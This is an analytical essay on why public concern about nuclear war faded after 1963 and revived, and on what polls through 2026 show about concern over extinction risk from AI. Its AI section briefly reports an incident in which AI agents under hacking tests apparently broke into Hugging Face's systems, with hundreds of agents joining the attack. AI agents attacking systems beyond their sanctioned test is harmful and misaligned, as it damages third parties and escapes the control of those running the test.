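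The dispute over antiballistic missiles, meant to shoot down incoming warheads, suggests that public concern depended heavily on how visible the weapons were. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, saw little public concern about the missiles either way. The army then chose sites near several large cities, and people in the suburbs protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile fields, and that August the Senate narrowly approved the system. Boyer found that most of the continuing debate involved strategists, a few columnists and a small group of arms-control specialists.

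Some opponents of nuclear weapons tried to make the danger vivid again. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students the film *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which contains graphic footage of the victims. Boyer reports that the students were more resistant to the idea of nuclear war immediately afterwards, but he doubts that this lasted. Fiske reads the same study as showing that the film made students more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but did not change the policies they supported. On either account the students reacted strongly, which is hard to reconcile with a numbness so deep that it had reorganised the whole personality, as Lifton sometimes described it.

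### The promise of reactors and the fear of them

Boyer thinks that hopes for civilian nuclear power helped crowd out fear of the bomb. The chief promoter was Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who ran the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s. Seaborg promised cheap electricity, medical wonders, plentiful food and a "junkless society" that would use nuclear processes to recycle its waste. In a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", he answered no, but he left out weapons. In 1967 President Johnson called nuclear power the key to a golden age. That year the strategist Albert Wohlstetter remarked that such hopes had served as "an emotional counterweight" to thoughts of destruction.

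This evidence shows what officials and magazines told the public, but not whether people who believed them worried less about war. The dates also fit this explanation poorly. President Eisenhower started his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, and the first American nuclear power station opened in 1957, so the hopeful story was already available during the fallout scare. The industry grew quickly only from the mid-1960s, and had 37 plants operating by 1973. Optimism about reactors may have helped keep concern low later in the decade, but it probably had little to do with the change of mood in 1963.

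Spencer Weart sees a different connection. According to Crease, Weart told him that a significant part of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war". On this view, the dread of the 1950s persisted as fear of reactors. This is compatible with Boyer's suggestion that reactors calmed people if they did so in the 1960s and frightened people in the 1970s, which is roughly what happened.

A shift of fear from nuclear war to reactors cannot explain the decline of 1963 and 1964, because few Americans feared reactors then. That fear grew several years later. In later episodes the two fears moved in the same direction. Wittner says that contamination from power stations in the late 1970s helped to revive fear of nuclear weapons. Weart himself thinks that fear of reactors declined after 1986 partly because the Cold War was ending, though he also attributes much of the decline to the effects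 of the Chernobyl accident.

That pattern suggests that people associated reactors with bombs, so that alarm about either could spread to the other. This agrees with Weart's general theory about nuclear images. His remark to Crease therefore better explains why reactors frightened people than what became of the fear of 1962.

### Strategists and deterrence

By the 1960s much of the thinking about nuclear war went on in research institutes such as the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the air force. Civilian specialists there used game theory and computer simulations, and much of their information was secret. Boyer argues that their work made nuclear policy so technical that ordinary citizens felt unable to judge it, and that it also reassured the public by concluding that large arsenals prevented war.

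Robert McNamara stated that conclusion in its best-known form in 1967. He said the United States had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union even after a Soviet surprise attack, so that an attack would mean "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor". Once both sides could do this, they would have no reason to build more weapons, and those they had could sit unused in silos and submarines for ever. In 1968 *Business Week* wrote that living with the bomb "has turned out to be less frightening than it once seemed".

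Boyer's two claims are in tension. He compares the public's grasp of nuclear strategy to a medieval peasant's grasp of Thomas Aquinas, but a theory that people hardly understood cannot have reassured them very much. The simpler idea that nobody would dare to start a nuclear war may have reassured them instead. Americans did not need McNamara or RAND to tell them this, since some people interviewed in 1946 already believed it. McNamara's speech also came four years too late to start the decline.

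The experts were less confident than their reputation suggested. Wohlstetter titled his 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" because he thought a surprise attack might succeed. After McNamara's speech, the Pentagon's actual war plan still gave priority to Soviet missile bases and other military targets, which made sense if the planners wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war as well as deter one. Religious critics objected to the threat itself. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and man. The complexity of nuclear strategy made it harder for such critics to argue with officials, and it may help explain why opponents struggled to win back an audience. But strategy had also been complicated and secret in 1959, when the public was deeply interested in fallout.

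### Vietnam and SANE

The Vietnam War is the most familiar explanation, and for the late 1960s it is a good one. American soldiers were dying every week, young men faced conscription, and television showed the fighting, while nuclear war was only a possibility. The 1969 poll in which 63 percent chose Vietnam and 2 percent chose the nuclear danger reflects this.

By 1966 the Vietnam War had become the main concern of SANE, an organisation founded to oppose nuclear weapons. At a board meeting in July that year, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of weapons shared item nine on a long agenda that otherwise dealt with Vietnam and related matters. According to the minutes, "the Vietnam issue must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended". Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament but had no choice.

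SANE's leaders then quarrelled over how closely to work with the radical wing of the antiwar movement. Benjamin Spock, the famous pediatrician and one of SANE's chairmen, wanted to join forces with it. In 1967 Cousins and Keys resigned, and Spock left soon afterwards. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. A few former members founded a small committee to continue the original work, without much success.

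However, the American escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965. By then Rabinowitch had been complaining about public indifference for a year, and the Student Peace Union had disbanded about nine months earlier. Some activists turned to Vietnam early. Students for Peace and Disarmament, a University of Wisconsin group formed in 1962 to oppose testing, dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 and organised a rally against American involvement in Vietnam. Students on other campuses may have done the same, but the war did not yet dominate the news for most Americans in 1963.

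Vietnam also doesn't explain why the silence lasted so long. The last great wave of antiwar demonstrations came in May 1970, and the final American evacuation from Saigon in April 1975. Yet Day and Cousins were still lamenting public apathy about nuclear weapons in 1975 and 1976, and public alarm did not return until around 1980. Wittner says the end of the war freed peace groups to take up the nuclear issue again, but if it did, they took several years to do so.

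Other problems had meanwhile taken some of the public's attention. TIME's *A Different Fourth*, a report on the *Hopes and Fears* study, said that nearly half of Americans in 1971 thought tensions at home might lead to "a real breakdown in this country". Vietnam and domestic conflict probably kept nuclear weapons out of people's minds for longer than the treaty alone would have.

### The student radicals

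Student activists had begun to break with SANE before either the treaty or the escalation in Vietnam. SANE worked through newspaper advertisements, famous sponsors and friendly politicians, and gave its student branch little freedom. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated SANE. In response, the board barred communists from membership and expelled the New York branch. Linus Pauling and A. J. Muste resigned as directors, the student branch left, and students formed independent groups that preferred marches to advertisements. In February 1962 about 5,000 of them went to Washington to protest testing and the arms race.

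Many of these students moved on to Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the New Left. Todd Gitlin, who had helped to lead the Washington protest, became its president in 1963. In its 1962 founding statement, the students described their moment as decisive, as starkly as Cousins or Russell ever did. They said they felt that "we may be the last generation in the experiment with living".

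A year later SDS had almost stopped working on the problem. In its 1963 manifesto, written soon after the test ban was announced, SDS argued that the Kennedy administration sincerely wanted to avoid a general nuclear war and would reach the necessary agreements with Moscow. SDS thought the real danger was that American leaders would fight smaller wars to protect business interests abroad. It sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods, where they found that people cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

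Boyer finds it remarkable that radicals who distrusted the government on everything else trusted it not to blow up the world. Their reasoning also supports the simpler explanation, because even people who had recently thought they might be the last generation took the test ban treaty as a sign that the risk had fallen.

The break with SANE helps explain why antinuclear groups lost their youngest and most energetic members as public concern faded, but it cannot explain the mood of the whole country. Most Americans who stopped worrying about fallout in 1963 had probably never heard of SDS, which even at its height in 1968 had only about 7,000 national members and upward of 40,000 people in local branches.

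### Whether less fear was reasonable

Boyer first says that Americans had "little objective basis" for their complacency, citing evidence about tests, missiles and warheads. A few pages later he accepts that fear depends on how likely people think a war is as well as on the size of the arsenals, and that less fear therefore had "a certain rational basis". The second statement is better supported, because the number and power of the weapons determine how bad a war would be but are much weaker evidence of whether anyone will start one.

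In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) likewise divides the risk of nuclear war into its likelihood and its consequences, and calls both highly uncertain. The risk is the product of the two, so it can fall while one of them rises. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Suppose that in 1962 the chance of a nuclear war was 2 percent a year, and that a war would have killed a third of all Americans. An average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war that year was then 2 percent times one-third, or 1 in 150. Suppose that by 1970 a war fought with larger arsenals would have killed two-thirds of Americans, but the chance of war had dropped to 0.5 percent a year. The chance of dying was then 0.5 percent times two-thirds, or 1 in 300. Each person's risk had halved because war was only a quarter as likely, even though it would have killed twice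 the share of Americans.

With the damage doubled, the risk falls only if the probability of war drops by more than half. If it had dropped from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, the chance of dying would have risen to 1 in 100. Even an annual risk of 1 in 300 adds up to almost 5 percent over fifteen years.

The answer can change again if deaths in other countries count. In the invented example, the probability of war fell to a quarter of its earlier level. If a larger war in 1970 would have killed more than four times as many people worldwide as a war in 1962, perhaps because of a nuclear winter, then expected deaths worldwide rose even though the average American was safer. Scouras counts nuclear winter among the major uncertainties.

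There are good reasons to think that war had become less likely, though nobody knows the real probabilities. Leaders on both sides had frightened themselves over Cuba in 1962. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and for the rest of the decade they avoided another confrontation as direct. But both countries also kept more missiles ready to launch at short notice, which left more room for accidents. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, the United States put its forces on a higher alert to warn the Soviet Union. Such moments may have caused brief alarm, but in 1975 a writer in the *Atlantic* asked who still thought about nuclear war except during a crisis or an alert.

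People who became less afraid between 1961 and 1965 were probably right that the risk had fallen, at least the risk of a deliberate war between the superpowers. They had judged it mainly from the news of the previous few months, which happened to be a fair guide to that risk in these years but would have been a poor guide to the chance of an accident.

It was less reasonable to stop paying attention. Governments can negotiate more easily in quiet years than during a crisis, and weapons designed in those years may still be in service when relations get worse. The United States and the Soviet Union did reach agreements in the late 1960s and early 1970s without much public pressure. But SALT I did not limit multiple warheads, and the missiles that carried them stayed on alert long after détente ended.

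## Theories of why public attention rises and falls

Most of Boyer's explanations for the decline after 1963 are specific to that decade. But Americans have also lost interest in poverty, pollution and other unsolved problems, and social scientists have looked for more general reasons. A general theory also has to explain revivals, because nuclear alarm came back around 1980 and again in 2022.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

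The best-known theory comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who wanted to explain the sudden surge of interest in pollution around 1970. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American attention rarely stays on any domestic problem for long, even a vital one. He thought public alarm depended less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of excitement and boredom, with five stages:

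1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Something dramatic, such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public notice. People are frightened but also confident that the country can soon solve the problem.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
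4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others are bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest is low but occasionally revives. The agencies and programmes created earlier survive, so the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

The atomic scientists' campaign of the 1940s fits this sequence fairly well. Hiroshima alarmed people, and many hoped for international control, then learned that it would mean giving up the American bomb and trusting the Soviet Union. The decline of 1963 does not fit, because people lost interest when they thought governments had begun to solve the problem without requiring sacrifices from them. Newspaper columnists wrote of euphoria as that wave of fear ended.

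Downs based his cycle on observation and did not test it with data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for it in 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a decade of concentrated activity, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In defence, 61 percent of the changes came in the 1940s. The pace then slowed but still averaged between four and five changes a year from 1950 to 1982, compared with about two in the 1930s. This supports Downs's claim that institutions outlast the public's interest. The study is weaker evidence that attention rises and falls independently of events, because the Second World War and the early Cold War explain the peak in defence, and the Depression explains those in agriculture and commerce.

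### Nuclear war and Downs's three features

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He thought those that do usually have three features to some degree: only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

Nuclear war seems to lack the first feature, since it threatened everyone and Downs had in mind problems that usually hurt less than 15 percent of the population, but it fits his reason for that feature, which was that most people don't suffer directly enough to stay interested. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints part of Downs's article, notes that economic conditions are a perennial concern in Gallup's polls on the most important problem, while most other issues come and go. People face high prices and layoffs all the time,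 whereas nobody suffers from a nuclear war that has not happened. By Downs's reasoning, a threat to everyone can lose the public's attention even more easily than poverty, which hurts millions of people every day. Fallout was the exception, because it reached people in peacetime.

The bomb did benefit powerful groups, such as the companies that built it and the towns that depended on air bases. More importantly, most Americans believed it protected them. Cutting smog would make driving more expensive or less convenient, but many people thought giving up the bomb would put their lives at risk.

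Simonpoli (2023) quotes Downs's view that a problem must be "dramatic and exciting" to hold the public's attention because many people consume news as entertainment. Hydrogen bomb tests had that quality. Once the tests moved underground, nuclear weapons lost their excitement, as Downs's third feature requires.

### Problems that compete for space

In Downs's theory, a problem fades mainly because people tire of it. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put more weight on competition from other problems. They treated public attention as a scarce resource and studied the places where people compete for it, which they called public arenas. A newspaper has a limited number of columns, Congress a limited number of days for hearings, and a campaign group a limited budget. Each arena therefore has a "carrying capacity", and a new problem can usually get in only if another loses space.

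The arenas also influence each other. A newspaper story can lead to a hearing, which produces more stories, so a problem can grow quickly once one arena takes it up. But its promoters have to keep supplying drama, often by redefining the problem. The scientists' campaign for international control and SANE's campaign against fallout were both about the bomb, but SANE described a new harm and made a new demand.

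In this model a few problems have "celebrity status", as the blog post *Celebrity status* puts it, quoting a later summary. Professionals and activists sustain attention to a larger group below them, and most problems get little attention. After 1963 nuclear weapons dropped from the top group to the middle one, where the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a few arms-control specialists and what remained of SANE kept some attention on the issue.

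*Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest another reason why a problem can worry most people and still get little priority. The model compares two equally severe problems, one that people know mainly from direct experience and one that they know mainly from what others tell them. When the two compete, the second gets lower priority, even if a majority is concerned about it. Nuclear war is an extreme case of the second kind. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the public's silence it explains.

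### Whether one worry crowds out another

The psychologist Elke Weber is the main source of the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so growing worry about one threat leaves less for others. On this view, the Vietnam War would have made Americans less afraid of nuclear war, as well as less likely to read or talk about it.

Most tests of this idea concern climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) report in their review, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, that concern about the climate seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test because it was so sudden and large. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought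 climate change just as serious as before, and on the fourth the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half. A surge of tweets about the virus would have lowered that share even if people had tweeted about the climate as often as before, but probably not by so much.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber co-wrote the paper, although its result went against her own hypothesis. However, Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite a study from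 Norway in which concern about the climate fell slightly.

War does not seem to crowd out other worries either. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compared surveys from January and autumn 2022 in all 27 European Union countries. Fear of climate change rose in 19 and fell in none. The unusually hot summer between the surveys may explain the rise, but if the war had strongly crowded out this fear, it should still have fallen in at least one country. In Ukraine itself, Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a survey of 2,014 adults from autumn 2023. Fifty-two percent said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49 percent were rather or very worried that severe weather linked to climate change would affect them personally within three years. There is no pre-war figure for comparison, but the survey shows that many people still worried about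 severe weather during the war.

Other surveys appear to show the opposite. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns* reports that concern about climate change fell by 6.5 to 10 percentage points in five European countries from 2022 to 2025. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, found that worries about security and living costs had pushed climate change slightly down Europeans' list of concerns between 2020 and 2024.

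But a subject can fall on a list of top problems without people worrying about it less. If each person can name only one problem, the shares must add up to 100 percent. When foreign affairs took over most of Gallup's answers in the autumn of 1962, other subjects had to lose ground, even if nobody worried about them any less. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* found that in the 1970s pollution largely disappeared from the "biggest problem" lists, although polls that asked about it directly showed lasting support for protecting the environment. Likewise, the 1969 poll in which almost nobody named nuclear war does not necessarily show that people had become less worried about it.

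A new crisis can enlarge the total audience and draw attention to related subjects while taking it from less related ones. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, studied 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky from before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. Nearly half the users who had mostly reposted about the war in Ukraine switched to mostly reposting about Iran. Users who had followed the Israeli-Palestinian conflict were more likely to keep reposting about it, and many people who had rarely reposted about any of these wars began to do so. Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, and a repost doesn't show how worried someone is.

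### What the theories predict about a quiet danger

These theories, together with Mueller's finding that expectations of war followed the news, suggest three accounts of what drives public attention. These accounts make different predictions about attention to a danger that persists without any incident.

| What drives attention | If the danger persists without incident | What brings attention back |
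|---|---|---|
| Events | it fades within months and stays low | a crisis, an accident or a threat |
| Its own rhythm | it fades, as it would even if incidents continued | nothing in particular |
| Campaigners and officials | it lasts as long as they keep working at it | a new campaign, or leaders who talk about the danger |

All three theories fit the quiet years after 1963, when there were few nuclear crises, the public had had time to get bored, and most campaigners had left, so the revivals are a better test of them.

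### The Freeze movement, 1979 to 1983

In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never ratified SALT II, the second treaty from the arms talks. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, published a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It became the founding document of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.

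Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, describes how the nuclear freeze campaign grew. In western Massachusetts, activists led by Randall Kehler collected over 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980. The measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan. Once in office, Reagan increased military spending, and members of his administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war. More than 100 books on nuclear fear came out between 1980 and 1982. In April 1982, 650 communities held talks, vigils and film showings during Ground Zero Week, and that June the movement held what Maar calls the largest political demonstration in American history.

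The campaigners deserve only part of the credit for this revival, because others had already proposed a freeze. President Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield proposed one for long-range weapons in 1979, but neither proposal set off a mass movement. The campaign also drew attention to an opinion that most people already held. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60 percent favoured a freeze, although 43 percent did not know the campaign existed. Fiske reports that support for a mutual freeze had held firm for decades.

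By 1982, relations with Moscow had changed, and so had the way the American government talked about nuclear war. In the *Newsweek* poll, a third of respondents thought Reagan's policies were making nuclear war more likely. Meyer and Imig argue in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that the activity of interest groups always depends on their political environment, and the Freeze is a good example. Mueller found that expectations of war mostly followed the previous few months' news. If so, the invasion of Afghanistan alone could not have kept people alarmed for more than two years, but officials and campaigners kept the subject in the news.

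Officials also tried to calm the alarm. In April 1982 one White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze could take over public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". His warning is close to Hilgartner and Bosk's view of attention. The administration set up a group to oppose the freeze, and another aide suggested adopting the movement's language. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles. Maar argues that this announcement took momentum from the movement, and that politicians who used the freeze to win votes diluted it. The freeze was not a deciding issue in the 1984 election.

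The events of 1983 are hard to reconcile with the idea that public attention simply follows the news. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and in November new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Yet according to Powell, the feeling that nuclear war was close peaked in 1982, before either event. Boredom could explain the decline, and so could Reagan's promise of a defence against missiles. But Gallup's figures from the end of 1983 show that the feeling had faded only a little.

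### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and President Putin put its nuclear forces on high alert within days. An annual survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, shows the effect on public concern. In November 2022, 69 percent of Americans were concerned about a nuclear war, up from 61 percent the year before. The share who were "extremely concerned" rose from 26 to 33 percent, and concern about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States rose from 60 to 71 percent.

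These were the highest figures for nuclear war since the survey began in 2018, and they rose more than those for any other concern in the survey. But most of the people who were concerned in 2022 would probably have said they were concerned a year earlier, when hardly anyone was talking about nuclear war, so the question is a poor measure of how much attention people pay to it.

No new mass movement was behind this rise, so campaigning cannot explain it. The effect of events is harder to separate from the effect of officials' statements, since Putin's threats were both. That October, a few weeks before the survey, President Biden also compared the danger to the Cuban missile crisis.

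Polls don't show clearly whether the alarm has lasted. Verasight's figure of 32 percent from October 2024 doesn't answer the question, because that poll asked how likely a war was, not how concerned people were. On Bluesky, the number of reposts about the war in Ukraine stayed fairly steady from September 2025 to August 2026. That counts against the idea that people inevitably get bored while a war goes on, although many may have lost interest before 2025. Some users whose attention had switched to Iran also turned back to Ukraine in the summer of 2026.

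Events best explain the timing of both revivals. Downs allowed for revivals but did not explain why one would come in 1980 or 2022. Competition between problems can explain why one loses public attention, but a problem does not return just because a competing one fades. For example, public attention did not return to nuclear weapons when the Vietnam War ended.

The actions of campaigners and officials better explain why the revival of nuclear dread in the early 1980s became a mass movement and the 2022 revival did not. Only they could keep the public's attention on a danger that grew for years without an incident. Earlier proposals for a nuclear freeze suggest that this would be difficult, because the public largely ignored the idea until relations with Moscow broke down.

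## What drives public attention to existential risk from AI

The claim that AI could wipe out humanity, or take away its control over its own future, has had two bursts of publicity so far, the first from two open letters in 2023 and the second from a series of incidents and warnings in 2026. Polls give some idea of whether events and campaigners affect public concern about AI as they affected nuclear dread. But Our World in Data cautions that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, and many of the most alarming percentages come from questions with no earlier results for comparison.

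### Many people believe it, but few call it important

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of the people who named it did not expect it to cause extinction. They were presumably thinking of jobs or some other nearer problem.

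People can care about the danger from AI and still rank the cost of living above it, so a low ranking doesn't mean they don't care. But AI's low ranking resembles the result of the 1969 poll in which almost nobody named nuclear war.

Even fewer people choose AI when they can name only one problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, no more than 1 percent named advances in computers and technology at any point between April and September 2026, while 31 percent named an economic problem in September. Gallup may have counted some people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment, so 1 percent probably understates concern about AI in general. But Gallup would probably have counted fear of extinction from AI under computers and technology.

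Far more people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans around 1 April how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Many more were very concerned about nearer harms, such as deepfakes (63 percent), loss of privacy (54 percent) and the replacement of human jobs (45 percent).

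These answers are not very firm. When YouGov asked in another survey whether "a technology" would end the human race, 41 percent were concerned, a lower figure than for AI alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the broader question covered nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI, so the figure should have been higher. People may have been reacting to the word "AI" as much as to the idea of extinction.

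### The dip after 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In a YouGov (2023) poll on 3 April, less than two weeks after the first letter, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI might end the human race. The share was 43 percent in November (YouGov, 2023). It had dropped to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

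Four other questions with fixed wording show how general opinion of AI changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, and YouGov asked whether its effects on society would be negative. All figures are percentages.

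| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46 (Apr), 43 (Nov) | 36 (Dec) | 37 (Mar), 43 (Jun) | 45 (Apr) |
| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | – | 34 (Dec) | 40 (Mar), 47 (Jun) | 46 (Apr) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 44 (Apr) | 55 (Mar), 53 (Sep) |

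Worry about extinction dipped but recovered before the events of 2026. The later YouGov samples were small, with a margin of error of about four points, so the readings of 43, 45 and 46 percent are practically the same. The drop to 36 percent is too large to be due to chance alone. The April 2023 reading is the least comparable because YouGov asked the question last in a three-question poll, whereas in April 2026 it came thirtieth, after a long list of other harms from AI.

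Pew's figures jumped from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and hardly moved after 2023. Both letters came out during the jump, but so did the first months of ChatGPT, so these polls cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT.

The recovery in 2025 looks like part of a broader turn against AI. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points, about twice the rise in worry about extinction. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People who have come to dislike AI may be more likely to agree with any danger a pollster mentions, much as people in the 1940s who were gloomy about war were also gloomy about the economy.

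General pessimism cannot explain everything, though. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of American workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 percent, while worry about human extinction rose over roughly the same period.

### Incidents, warnings and an accord in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents could hack, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, concluded that the agents it was testing were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

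People inside the industry also issued warnings. In July, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Common Dreams reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about winning the AI race than protecting the public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of slowing down. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace development.

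Politicians took up the subject before much of the public called it important. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent systems. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

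Four polls on the danger of AI or on pausing its development came out that month. As with nuclear war, a cluster of surveys suggests that editors and pollsters were paying more attention to the subject. It is harder to tell whether their readers were more worried than before.

The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Seventeen percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate risk. Headlines gave the combined figure of 63 percent, though the largest of the three groups had chosen "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the poll alongside recent warnings from industry figures. Without a poll from before those warnings, it is impossible to tell whether they changed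 anyone's mind.

Quinnipiac reported on 30 September that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure in April was 45 percent, but the gap does not show that fear had soared. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov asked whether it "will" end the human race. YouGov also had 18 percent who were not sure, compared with about 2 percent at Quinnipiac. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure only to 54 percent, but the difference in wording could easily account for the rest of the gap.

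Quinnipiac's other question is more useful because the pollster repeated the wording. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September. The attack, the August reports and the warnings from insiders all came between the last two polls, yet the change was within the margin of error. That is good evidence against a large effect on people's general opinion of AI. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can be alarmed by agents that break into a company without expecting AI to harm their own daily life.

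Support for a pause varied even more with the wording. In September, 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 48 percent in the Politico poll favoured a pause, and 68 percent of likely voters in Data for Progress's poll supported the Sanders-Casar bill. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 47 percent chose to slow development instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. The three September polls were taken within a few weeks of each other, so most of the 38-point spread must come from differences in their questions and samples.

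Opinion in other rich countries seems to be similar. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports these shares from Politico's wider poll of 12,407 people: 50.8 percent in Britain, 50.2 in Canada, 48.3 in France, 47.7 in the United States and 45.1 in Germany. It describes them as the shares who see a risk from uncontrolled development, but the American figure matches the share who wanted a pause, so the figures probably measure support for a pause.

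### The nuclear explanations applied to AI

The table compares possible causes of attention in the nuclear record with the evidence on AI up to early October 2026.

| Possible driver | Nuclear record | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible incidents | fallout and the Berlin crisis raised fear | contradicted for general opinion, untested for fear of extinction |
| Warnings from insiders | most people stayed unworried in 1946 | untested |
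| Reassuring agreements | public attention faded after the 1963 treaty | untested |
| Benefits that offset fear | possible for reactors in the later 1960s | mostly contradicted |
| Expert language | may have kept critics from regaining an audience | untested |
| Competing issues | Vietnam prolonged the silence | supported for salience |

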